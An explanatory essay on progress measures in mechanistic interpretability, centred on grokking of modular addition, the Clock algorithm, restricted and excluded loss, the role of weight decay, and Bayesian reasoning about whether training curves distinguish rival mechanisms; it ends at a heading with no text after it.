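# Progress measures derived from a hypothesized mechanism as evidence for that mechanism

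## Mechanisms, grokking and measures of hidden progress

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets through repeated small corrections. The people who build the network choose this procedure without specifying the computation that results. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that computation. It typically produces an account of a mechanism, which is a step-by-step description of how the network turns inputs into outputs.

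Researchers mostly test a hypothesized mechanism on the finished network. But any mechanism must form during training, so the hypothesis usually also implies that certain quantities rose or fell as the network learned. Researchers can check this on copies of the network saved during training. A quantity that tracks the formation of a mechanism in this way is a progress measure. If its curve matches the prediction, how much this supports the hypothesized mechanism depends on which other mechanisms would have produced the same curve.

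### A small network as an example

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a simple version of the architecture behind modern language models, on modular addition. The network receives two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 112 and has to give the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by 113. Sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, where 5 hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Each number is entered as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

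For every question the network computes 113 scores, called logits, one per possible answer. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all 113 exponentials. The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction, and accuracy is the share of questions on which the prediction is right. Loss is a finer measure than accuracy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over the questions. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7, and one that assigns the right answer a probability near 1 on every question has a loss near zero.

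There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues used 30% of them, about 3,800, as training data and held back the rest as test data. Each training step calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the training data, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower that loss. It also shrinks the weights slightly towards zero (weight decay). Because the test data play no part in training, accuracy on them shows whether the network generalizes to new questions or has only memorized the training answers.

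A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training. Any analysis that works on the finished network also works on a checkpoint, including ablation, in which a researcher removes or replaces a component to see what depends on it. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has a side path that carries information around its main block of neurons. When they set the path's contribution to zero, accuracy did not change and the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. When they replaced the contribution with its average value, the loss rose to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. They left the path out of their account of the mechanism. This is reasonable because all three losses are tiny, but it required a judgment that tripling or nearly quadrupling the loss was too small a change to matter.

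### Grokking

Researchers became interested in small networks of this kind because of an accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two researchers at OpenAI, left some arithmetic experiments running for days instead of hours and found that networks which had only memorized their sums could now solve new ones. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) named the phenomenon, which is generalization to unseen inputs long after a network has fitted its training data.

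Power and colleagues trained a small transformer to fill in missing cells in tables of operations on abstract symbols. In the most striking run, the operation was division modulo 97 and half of the table served as training data. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. They had chosen the settings for this run, including no weight decay, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task of composing permutations, with 25 to 30% of the table available, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With plentiful data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together.

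Grokking is also sensitive to the strength of weight decay. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained more than a thousand tiny networks under different settings. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorized, and with somewhat more, they memorized first and generalized later. With even more, they generalized without the delay, and with too much, they learned nothing. The network of Nanda and colleagues is in the range where grokking occurs. It fits its training data early, but its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data.

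When accuracy stays flat for a long time and then jumps, the accuracy curve alone cannot show what happened during the plateau. Training may have been a random search that eventually found a solution, or it may have built the solution gradually, without improving accuracy until the jump.

Accuracy may be part of the trouble, because it measures only whether the top logit is the right one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that a right-or-wrong score can jump while the probability of the right answer improves smoothly. Switching to a smoother score does not help with grokking, however. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the loss on held-out data rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. If there is steady progress in such a run, one has to look for it inside the network.

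Pearce and colleagues give a simple example of how a sudden drop in test loss can hide gradual progress. They trained a network on strings of 30 binary digits to report whether the first three contained an odd number of 1s. Most of the weights moved smoothly from a memorizing arrangement to a generalizing one, but the test loss dropped sharply when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the 27 irrelevant digits.

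Nanda and colleagues also had a practical motive. Larger models sometimes acquire capabilities abruptly, some of them unwelcome, and the team hoped that a quantity that changes earlier and more smoothly would help people understand these jumps and perhaps predict them.

### What counts as a progress measure

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "progress measure" for any single number that depends on the current state of training and predicts how much longer the network needs to succeed. Nanda and colleagues wanted a metric that changes before the jump, more smoothly than the jump, and is causally linked to it. The survey by Barez and colleagues gives the current definition, a single number computed from a model's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms and can therefore track the mechanism before behaviour changes.

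These definitions differ. Barak and colleagues require a forecast, while Nanda and colleagues concede that their own measures cannot predict when the jump will come. The survey's definition doesn't require a forecast, but it does require a link to the mechanism. Calling a curve a progress measure in the survey's sense therefore assumes that the mechanism exists and that the curve tracks it, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use the measure as evidence. Whether a given number tracks a given mechanism has to be argued case by case, and the argument depends a good deal on where the number came from.

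A progress measure can come from a theory of learning. Barak and colleagues studied networks that must find a few relevant bits among many irrelevant ones. They proved for simplified cases that training gradually amplifies the relevant bits, then looked for signs of this amplification in actual training runs. Researchers can define this kind of measure without first analyzing the inner workings of a trained network.

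Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered their finished network and concluded that it places numbers on circles, at a handful of frequencies, and adds them as angles. From this account they built restricted loss, which keeps only those frequencies, and excluded loss, which removes them. Their main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A network that Pearce and colleagues trained on addition modulo 67 used 4, 5, 7 and 26, and the frequencies varied in their other runs. Because the frequencies differ between networks, the definitions of both losses leave them unspecified, and Nanda and colleagues identified them from the finished network.

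A general statistic presupposes no mechanism. The most studied one is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued in *Omnigrok* that generalizing solutions lie near a particular norm, w_c. A network that starts with a larger norm, w₀, quickly finds a nearby solution that fits only the training data, then moves toward w_c as weight decay shrinks its weights. If the norm shrinks exponentially at a rate γ, this takes a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so halving γ doubles the time. Liu and colleagues found this inverse relation in a toy network. They also produced grokking on images of handwritten digits by increasing the initial weights and cutting the training set to 1,000 images, and almost eliminated it on an arithmetic task by keeping the norm small.

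Researchers still dispute whether the norm drives grokking or merely accompanies it. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking under penalties on quantities other than the usual norm. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen level. These networks grokked at every level tested, so they did not need a particular norm, but the delay grew exponentially with the level, by a factor of about 19 across the range. The effect changed when the network included a standard normalization layer, which breaks the link between the size of the weights and the function they compute. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm may govern when a network generalizes while the formation of circuits governs what it learns, though they did not manipulate the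 circuits.

The weight-norm results show that a quantitative prediction about training can be correct without involving any algorithm. The derivation of the waiting time would be the same whether the network added angles or did something else. Most other general statistics don't involve an algorithm either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) lists several, including the share of inactive neurons and the change in output when 10% of the weights are set to zero. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how robustly a network's internal representations separate inputs with different answers. They found gradual improvement before the jump on modular addition, permutations and parity, three tasks with different known solutions. Because the gradual improvement appears in all three, it can't distinguish between mechanisms by itself, but Chou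 and colleagues hold that their finer geometric measures can do so at a structural level.

### Can the history of training choose between mechanisms?

A network's training history matters as evidence because the finished network does not always reveal a single mechanism. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes how a team at MIT followed up on the work of Nanda and colleagues and found that networks that grok modular addition do not always use the same "clock" algorithm. Even for a given network, more than one account may pass researchers' tests. A rival mechanism is a different account that fits the finished network about as well, and the hope is that the two accounts will differ in what they predict for the middle of training.

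Claims about which mechanism a network contains are easy to confuse with claims about how that mechanism formed. A falling weight norm may be good evidence that weight decay drove the change but no evidence about the algorithm. A smoothly falling restricted loss may show that certain frequencies gradually became more important without showing what the network does with them. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish research that tries to explain training from research that uses training as a tool, for example to distinguish competing explanations of a trained model.

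The best-known argument for looking at training is Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. Saphra criticizes the habit of examining only the final state of a model and then telling a story about what its parts are for. She draws on evolutionary biology to show how such stories can be wrong. A structure that was useful early in training may be vestigial by the end, like the human tailbone. It may also be a side effect that never did anything, or exist only because some other structure came first. Saphra thinks ablating parts of the finished model does not fully remove these worries, because intervening on a few units can miss their interactions with the rest and can put the model in conditions where it behaves erratically.

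Saphra gives an example in which training history separated two explanations. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the finished models fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that some runs had become trapped in the worse cluster, but those runs might just as well have been slow ones that would eventually move to the better cluster. Both explanations fit the finished models equally well, but they predict different behaviour over time, so checkpoints could help distinguish them. Models central to either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models did cross to the better cluster. This evidence favoured trapping, which is a claim about how the models came to differ, not about the algorithm inside any of them.

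Saphra proposes that researchers apply whatever analysis they use on the final checkpoint to several earlier checkpoints too. Saphra also acknowledges a limit of this method: "Causal claims require interventions!" Biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for a natural experiment, and claims based on watching a network train may need similar experiments. Some claims, Saphra adds, don't require any training history, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property of the input.

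In a later Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra described the results of such an experiment. Some image classifiers develop neurons that respond almost exclusively to one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, which is evidence against the natural assumption that the classifier needs them. Saphra also offered a positive test. If a structure is responsible for a function, one might "expect the structure and the function to arise together". Grokking complicates this test because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a generalizing circuit can develop while the network still relies on memorization. The structure may therefore be well advanced before the function appears. The test is much weaker if researchers accept any delay between the two than if they predict its length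 beforehand.

The same survey observes that researchers typically derive progress measures by analyzing the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints, and that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective in this way. This limits what a progress curve can prove. Suppose a measure scores how well the network does using only the parts that the final network relies on. The score will be good at the last checkpoint, because the researcher chose the parts that way, and poor at the first, where the weights are random. The score must therefore improve in between under any account of the mechanism that names those parts, and only the timing and shape of the improvement can be informative. A retrospective measure can also miss earlier versions of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carry out an algorithm change during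 training while the algorithm itself persists. A measure tied to the final components would show the mechanism forming when those components took over, even though the network had already been using it for some time.

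## Modular addition: restricted and excluded loss in the original study

Nanda and colleagues built restricted and excluded loss from a detailed account of how one small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The transformer first looks up each input number's embedding, a list of 128 values learned in training. Four attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the input to another, then combine the embeddings of *a* and *b* at the position of the equals sign. In the next layer, each of 512 neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into the 113 logits.

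Each training step used all the training questions, so one step was one epoch. Training lasted 40,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, so weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the mechanism they found Fourier multiplication. Others call it the Clock algorithm.

The algorithm begins by placing each number on a circle. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 to *a* moves the point by 14/113 of a full turn. The embedding holds the point's two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The network needs only a table with 113 entries for this step.

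The network then has to add the two angles. It can do this with products of the coordinates:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Taking the remainder after division by 113 requires no separate step, because subtracting 113 from *a* + *b* changes the angle by exactly *k* full turns, which leaves the point where it was. The products are harder to compute, since most operations in a transformer are weighted sums. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the attention heads and the neurons produce the products jointly. The Pizza algorithm, an alternative that other researchers proposed later, differs at this step.

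For every possible answer *c*, the network then compares the summed angle with the angle of *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For each answer *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers, so the final weights can do this step as a weighted sum. The result is a cosine that equals 1 for the correct answer and is smaller for all others. The logit of *c* is the weighted sum of these cosines over the five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

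A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total over the two frequencies is far below the correct answer's. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is clearly negative. When all five waves are added, only the correct answer has a high total.

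### Evidence from the finished network

The input format does not push the network towards using waves. Nanda and colleagues looked for waves with a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 values as a sum of waves at 56 frequencies plus a constant. The embedding had substantial weight at only six of these frequencies, and one of the six played no significant part later in the network.

The weights from the neurons to the logits were equally sparse. They could be reproduced with an error below 0.55% of their size from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues then measured the neurons' output along each direction. For example, the output along the cosine direction at frequency 14 was 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*). The two coefficients are nearly equal in size, and the trigonometric identity requires them to be exactly equal.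 For each of the ten directions, a single term in *a* + *b* explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

The formula, a sum of five cosines with five fitted coefficients, explained 95% of the variance in the 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this formula, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons' outputs with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

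The remaining evidence came from ablations. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. When Nanda and colleagues deleted only the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from assigning equal probability to every answer.

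The rise in loss to 5.27 is stronger evidence than the 70% fall, because it shows that the network cannot answer at all without the ten directions. The fall shows that the rest of the logits are not needed, but both losses are tiny and accuracy is perfect before and after. Nanda and colleagues had treated a near quadrupling of the loss as negligible when they left the side path out of their account, so a fall of similar size is weak evidence.

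Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave similar results. Each relied on three or four key frequencies, and removing these raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. The cosine formula fit less well in some other settings. It explained only 64% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 80% of all questions, although that network's test accuracy was above 99.95%.

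### How the two losses are defined

Both measures start from a checkpoint's logits on all 12,769 questions. For each answer *c*, these logits form a table with 113 rows for *a* and 113 columns for *b*. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the table as a weighted sum of 12,769 components, each the product of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, where either wave may be constant. The transform loses no information, so one can set chosen components to zero, convert the rest back into logits and compute the loss.

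Restricted loss is the loss computed after setting every component of the logits to zero except the constant component and those that correspond to cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) at the five key frequencies. It is the loss the checkpoint would have if its answers depended only on the part of the logits that the Clock algorithm uses.

Excluded loss, conversely, is the loss on the training data alone after removing only the key frequencies. The training data matter because a network can do well on them either by memorizing the answers or by computing them. Nanda and colleagues reasoned that memorized answers have no regular pattern and so spread over all the frequency components. Removing the few key frequencies should therefore barely change the loss of a network that memorizes, but greatly increase the loss of one that uses the Clock algorithm.

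The filter used by Nanda and colleagues covers 20 components, the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five frequencies. These products can also form waves in *a* − *b*, which the algorithm does not need. In an earlier forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) described a narrower filter with only the two waves in *a* + *b* at each frequency. They called restricted loss "trig loss" and computed excluded loss for one frequency at a time.

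Nanda and colleagues also mention a variant of excluded loss that does not need the frequencies of the finished network. At each checkpoint, they remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn and record the largest resulting loss. The curves were broadly similar, which makes it less likely that the shape of the excluded-loss curve is a by-product of choosing the frequencies after training. The variant still assumes that frequencies are the right units for dividing up the logits.

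### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues computed both losses throughout training, along with the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. They applied the Gini coefficient to the sizes of the Fourier components in the embedding and in the weights leading to the logits. It is zero if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a few dominate. They used these curves to divide training into three phases.

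| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | low |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls | falls sharply |

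During memorization, excluded loss falls together with training loss. Deleting the key frequencies makes little difference to the training loss, so the network is learning the training answers without them.

The middle phase is the most informative because excluded loss climbs steadily while training loss and test loss both stay flat for 8,000 epochs. The rise in excluded loss means that the components outside the key frequencies, on their own, fit the training data less and less well. Since the full network fits the training data as well as before, the key frequencies must be making up the difference, so one way of producing the training answers is gradually replacing another.

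Nanda found this surprising. In the comments on the forum post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked why training would strengthen a generalizing circuit that is still too weak to be useful, given that weight decay penalizes the extra weights. Nanda replied that the network probably weakens its memorizing weights at the same time, but he had not investigated this enough to be confident.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the Clock circuit is good enough by the cleanup phase for weight decay to remove what is left of the memorized answers. Test loss drops only then. On this reading, the sudden change in grokking is the removal of memorization, which happens after most of the circuit has formed.

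A run without weight decay served as a control. It never generalized, and its excluded loss did not rise, so long training alone does not raise excluded loss. The four networks with different starting weights went through the same phases. All finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each.

The Gini coefficient is the least reliable sign of the algorithm among these quantities. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. Several reached near-perfect test accuracy, and at the best setting the cosine formula explained 86% to 89% of the variance in their logits. Yet the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were only 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks trained with weight decay. A network can apparently compute much the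 same function without concentrating its embedding on a few frequencies, so weight decay may partly explain the coefficient's sharp rise during cleanup.

### How steady growth can look sudden

A simplified calculation shows how a circuit can grow steadily while the loss changes abruptly. Suppose the logit of the correct answer exceeds each of the other 112 by the same margin *m*. The loss is then

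ln(1 + 112*e*⁻ᵐ)

A margin of 0 gives a loss of 4.73, the same as guessing uniformly. A margin of 5 gives 0.56, and a margin of 10 gives 0.005. The finished network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ requires a margin of about 20.

If the margin grows at a constant rate from 0 to 20, almost the whole drop in loss on a linear scale takes place in the first quarter of this growth, and the curve looks flat afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, which is needed to see values as small as 10⁻⁷, most of the drop comes later. The loss falls by a factor of about 8 in the first quarter and by a factor of more than two million in the remaining three. The curve bends on both scales, even though the margin grows at the same rate throughout.

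This doesn't yet explain why test loss stays high for so long, because the calculation leaves out memorization. On questions outside the training data, the memorizing part of the network in effect adds noise. Suppose it adds 20 to the logit of one wrong answer, a different one for each question. The test loss is then about 20, 15 and 10 at margins of 0, 5 and 10. Even at a margin of 10, where the generalizing circuit alone would give a loss of 0.005, the network gets every test question wrong and does worse than guessing. If weight decay then removes the noise while the margin stays at 10, test loss falls from 10 to 0.005 without any change in the circuit.

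This noise barely affects restricted loss. An irregular pattern spreads its energy about evenly over the 12,769 Fourier components, and the filter keeps only 21 of them. The remaining noise has less than 0.2% of the original energy and about 4% of the original typical size. Restricted loss therefore stays close to 4.73, 0.56 and 0.005 as the margin grows, while test loss remains far above the loss from guessing.

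Nanda and Lieberum's results are consistent with this. Their trig loss was almost identical on the training and test data, as expected if the filter removes what the network has memorized. In the later paper, Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the key frequencies also improved accuracy during training. The network could already generalize at that point, apart from the noise.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for accuracy. Accuracy can jump if the strength the Fourier components need for the correct logit to overtake its strongest competitor is about the same on many test questions.

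The calculation also helps with the awkward fact that restricted loss is not especially smooth. Nanda and colleagues report a bend in it when grokking begins. The forum post goes further, describing an abrupt change in trig loss between epochs 8,000 and 12,000 and a drop in test loss only slightly later. Nanda and Lieberum took this to mean that the circuit forms rapidly at that stage, because each part becomes more useful as the others improve. The paper instead places the circuit's formation before epoch 9,400.

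A bend in the loss doesn't show which description is better, because a steadily growing margin would also produce one. The size of the cosine terms in the logits is a more direct measure, since it doesn't depend on the loss formula. Nanda and colleagues plotted these terms too, and found that they grew continuously throughout training, but with bends in their curves at the boundaries between phases. The evidence that real progress came before the jump is therefore strong, but the evidence that this progress was even is weaker.

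### The order of discovery

Nanda and Lieberum say they did not start from the Clock algorithm. Nanda wrote in the post, "I did not predict or understand this algorithm in advance." Lieberum noticed early on that activity inside the network was strongly periodic, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the trained network's weights. The measures came afterwards, since their definitions require the key frequencies and the trigonometric terms. Nanda and colleagues describe restricted and excluded loss as translations of ablations they had already run on the trained network.

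The hypothesis therefore did not depend on the intermediate checkpoints, and the curves could have contradicted it. For example, excluded loss might have stayed flat until epoch 9,400 and then jumped together with test accuracy. Some of the interpretation, however, came after the curves had been seen. Nanda and Lieberum call their idea that every circuit forms in an abrupt transition "admittedly post-hoc". The boundaries between the phases are also descriptions of the curves, and they changed between the post and the paper.

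Nanda and Lieberum used the curves to reject one explanation of grokking. The researcher Beren Millidge had suggested that a network which fits its training data may wander at random among weight settings that fit equally well until it finds one that generalizes. If so, the key frequencies should not become steadily more important before the jump. In the measured curves they do, and Nanda and Lieberum concluded that this disproves Millidge's explanation.

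The paper, however, calls a random walk insufficient on its own and favours an explanation that draws on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis. On this view, the random starting weights already contain weak fragments of many circuits, and training strengthens the useful ones. When Kokotajlo asked how this differs from a random walk, Nanda agreed that the two are hard to tell apart, since a fragment present at the start looks much like one the network found within the first 200 steps. The evidence for distinguishing them is "fairly weak". Nanda's favourite piece of evidence was an observation by the researcher Eric Michaud. The numbers form a circle when the final embedding is viewed along its two main directions, and they already form a rough circle when the untrained embedding is viewed along those same directions.

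The curves thus rule out a long random search that ends at the moment of grokking, but not a short one near the beginning of training. This dispute is about how the circuit formed, and a random search could have ended at the Clock algorithm or at another one. Whether the curves favour the Clock over a rival mechanism is a separate question.

### Restricted loss on subtraction

The same method gave a different result on subtraction, although subtracting *b* modulo 113 is the same as adding 113 − *b* and the identities change only in their signs. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97, again with 30% of the questions and a weight decay of 1. The networks grokked both addition and subtraction. On addition, restricted loss was 5.0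 × 10⁻⁸, about half the full network's loss of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, in agreement with the original study. On subtraction, the full network's loss was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, but restricted loss was 0.71, more than five million times higher.

To find out what the filter had removed, Furuta and colleagues split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a residual that neither accounts for. On subtraction, the key frequencies plus the residual gave a loss of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is still very good, while the key frequencies plus the other frequencies gave 0.56. So most of what the filter removes on subtraction is in the residual. But on addition, removing the residual improved the loss.

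Furuta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction networks hold useful information across all frequencies and even outside them. They had expected subtraction to resemble addition. The embeddings looked alike, but the later weights were lopsided, unlike those of the addition networks. One reason may be that the network uses the same embedding for both numbers, so to subtract, it must treat *a* and *b* differently at some later point, which addition does not require.

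This result limits how far the method carries over. If a researcher applied restricted loss to subtraction without checking, a network that answers perfectly would appear to have learned rather little. Nanda and colleagues made no claim about subtraction and describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task. In a later review of the forum post, Nanda wrote that the techniques are very specific to modular addition and that some details of even this model remained unexplained.

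The failure is mildly reassuring for addition because it means that a filter that keeps a few frequencies does not automatically give a low loss on every network that has grokked a modular operation. A low restricted loss on addition therefore provides some information about that network's logits.

### The role of weight decay

The squared weights fall while the circuit forms, and they fall faster during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues inferred from this that circuit formation probably happens because of weight decay. Their explanation is that the Clock circuit can reach a given training loss with smaller weights than memorization needs, so a constant pressure towards small weights favours it.

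The curves show only that the two changes coincide. Nanda and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the training procedure. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a substitute. Dropout worked as a substitute at two of the settings they tried, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. Some form of regularization therefore seems necessary in this setup, though it need not be weight decay.

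It is less clear how much weight decay a network needs to grok. Nanda and Lieberum found that a network with weight decay of 0.01 still grokked but took 60 times as long as one with weight decay of 1, and they argued that any amount above zero would eventually suffice. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates from 210 runs that the threshold for modular addition is about 0.016. It compares runs over the same length of training, so both findings can be right.

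Pracher and colleagues propose a more detailed mechanism for simpler networks trained with a different loss. In their theory, weight decay prevents the network from matching the training targets exactly, even after it answers every training question correctly. The small remaining error keeps strengthening the Fourier components that the task requires. The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and weight decay, and large grids of training runs confirmed this for both a simple network and a transformer. But the researchers point out that models whose internal features never change show the same relation, so the length of the delay is not evidence that features are growing.

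Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, dispute that weight decay can explain grokking in this way. They argue that work on progress measures has focused on how the weights change when weight decay dominates training, and has never shown why the resulting network should answer new questions correctly. According to their analysis, minimizing the weights only makes the embedding uniform, meaning that consecutive numbers end up close together, and whether the network generalizes depends on which questions were in the training data.

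They tested this by withholding blocks of questions from the training data. With modulus 97, a weight decay of 1 and a random 30% of the questions for training, test accuracy reached 100%. It peaked at 99% when they withheld every question in which both numbers were at most 30, and at 57% when they raised that limit to 60. When they withheld every question whose first number was at most 67, test accuracy stayed below 8% and grokking disappeared.

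These experiments show that weight decay is not sufficient. Nanda and colleagues had not claimed that it was, and they report that the amount of data also matters. Their networks trained on 10% or 20% of the questions failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs at the same weight decay. Gu and colleagues add that the arrangement of the data matters too.

Their own account is harder to accept. They propose a simpler progress measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and show that it moves in step with test loss for four different moduli. Yet in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, consecutive numbers are mostly not close together. At frequency 52 they are 52/113 of a turn apart, almost on opposite sides of the circle. At four of the five key frequencies they are farther apart than two randomly chosen numbers would be on average. A step of 1 also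 has no special status in modular addition, because multiplying every number by 2 leaves all the sums correct. Finally, the proposed distance isn't adjusted for the overall size of the embedding, so it falls whenever weight decay shrinks the whole embedding.

Two further results count against it. Gu and colleagues found that in transformers with more layers the distance kept falling while test accuracy rose and fell. Furuta and colleagues obtained grokking on addition, subtraction and multiplication with random embeddings frozen from the start, so the distance could not change. Gu and colleagues allow that the uniformity may lie in later representations and not in the embedding, but their measure, as defined, would not detect it then.

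## How far a correct prediction should shift belief between rival mechanisms

The curves of restricted and excluded loss were much as we would expect if a Clock circuit had been forming long before test accuracy jumped. They raise the probability of the Clock algorithm only if they would have been less likely under a rival mechanism, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

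Let M₁ and M₂ be two mechanisms that fit the finished network, let C be the training curve, and let K be everything researchers knew before they computed the curve. Then

P(M₁ | C, K) / P(M₂ | C, K) = [P(M₁ | K) / P(M₂ | K)] × [P(C | M₁, K) / P(C | M₂, K)]

The left side is the odds of M₁ to M₂ after observing the curve, and the first bracket is the odds before observing it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the curve if M₁ is correct divided by its probability if M₂ is correct. If this ratio is 1, the odds don't change, even if M₁ predicted the curve perfectly.

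K includes the ablations on the finished network. Some of these, especially deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output, are strong evidence and may already have given the Clock algorithm good odds. Including them in K ensures that they count only once and that the likelihood ratio measures what the curve adds.

This way of counting raises the problem of old evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces to Clark Glymour. A known result has a probability of 1, and conditioning on it changes nothing, so it seems that no known fact could support a hypothesis. Colin Howson replied that one should use the probabilities one would have assigned without knowing the result. The same method works for published curves, where the relevant likelihoods are those of a person who knows the results of every test of the finished network but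 has not yet looked at any earlier checkpoint.

A curve can be strong evidence about how an algorithm formed without being evidence about which algorithm formed. In an example with invented numbers, a network contains either algorithm A, with probability 0.7, or algorithm B, with probability 0.3, and each is as likely to have formed gradually as suddenly. Whichever algorithm forms, an early, smooth fall in restricted loss has a probability of 0.8 if it forms gradually and 0.1 if it forms suddenly. Researchers then observe such a fall.

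| | Probability before | Probability of the fall | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gradual | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.62 |
| A, sudden | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.08 |
| B, gradual | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.27 |
| B, sudden | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

The curve raises the odds of gradual formation eightfold, from 1:1 to 8:1, but leaves the probability of algorithm A at 0.7.

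Repeating the experiment doesn't change this. Nanda and colleagues saw the same phases in four more networks, which is useful evidence that such circuits generally form before the jump. But if each curve has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the algorithms, the five curves together also have a ratio of 1.

The example assumes that gradual formation is equally likely for both algorithms. If A formed gradually 90% of the time and B only 50% of the time, the fall would have a probability of 0.73 under A and 0.45 under B, and the odds for A would rise by a factor of 1.6. A curve can therefore be indirect evidence about which algorithm the model learned, but only if there is independent reason to think that one algorithm is more likely to form gradually than the other. Training runs in which researchers had identified the algorithm by other means might provide such a reason.

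### The end of the curve is already known

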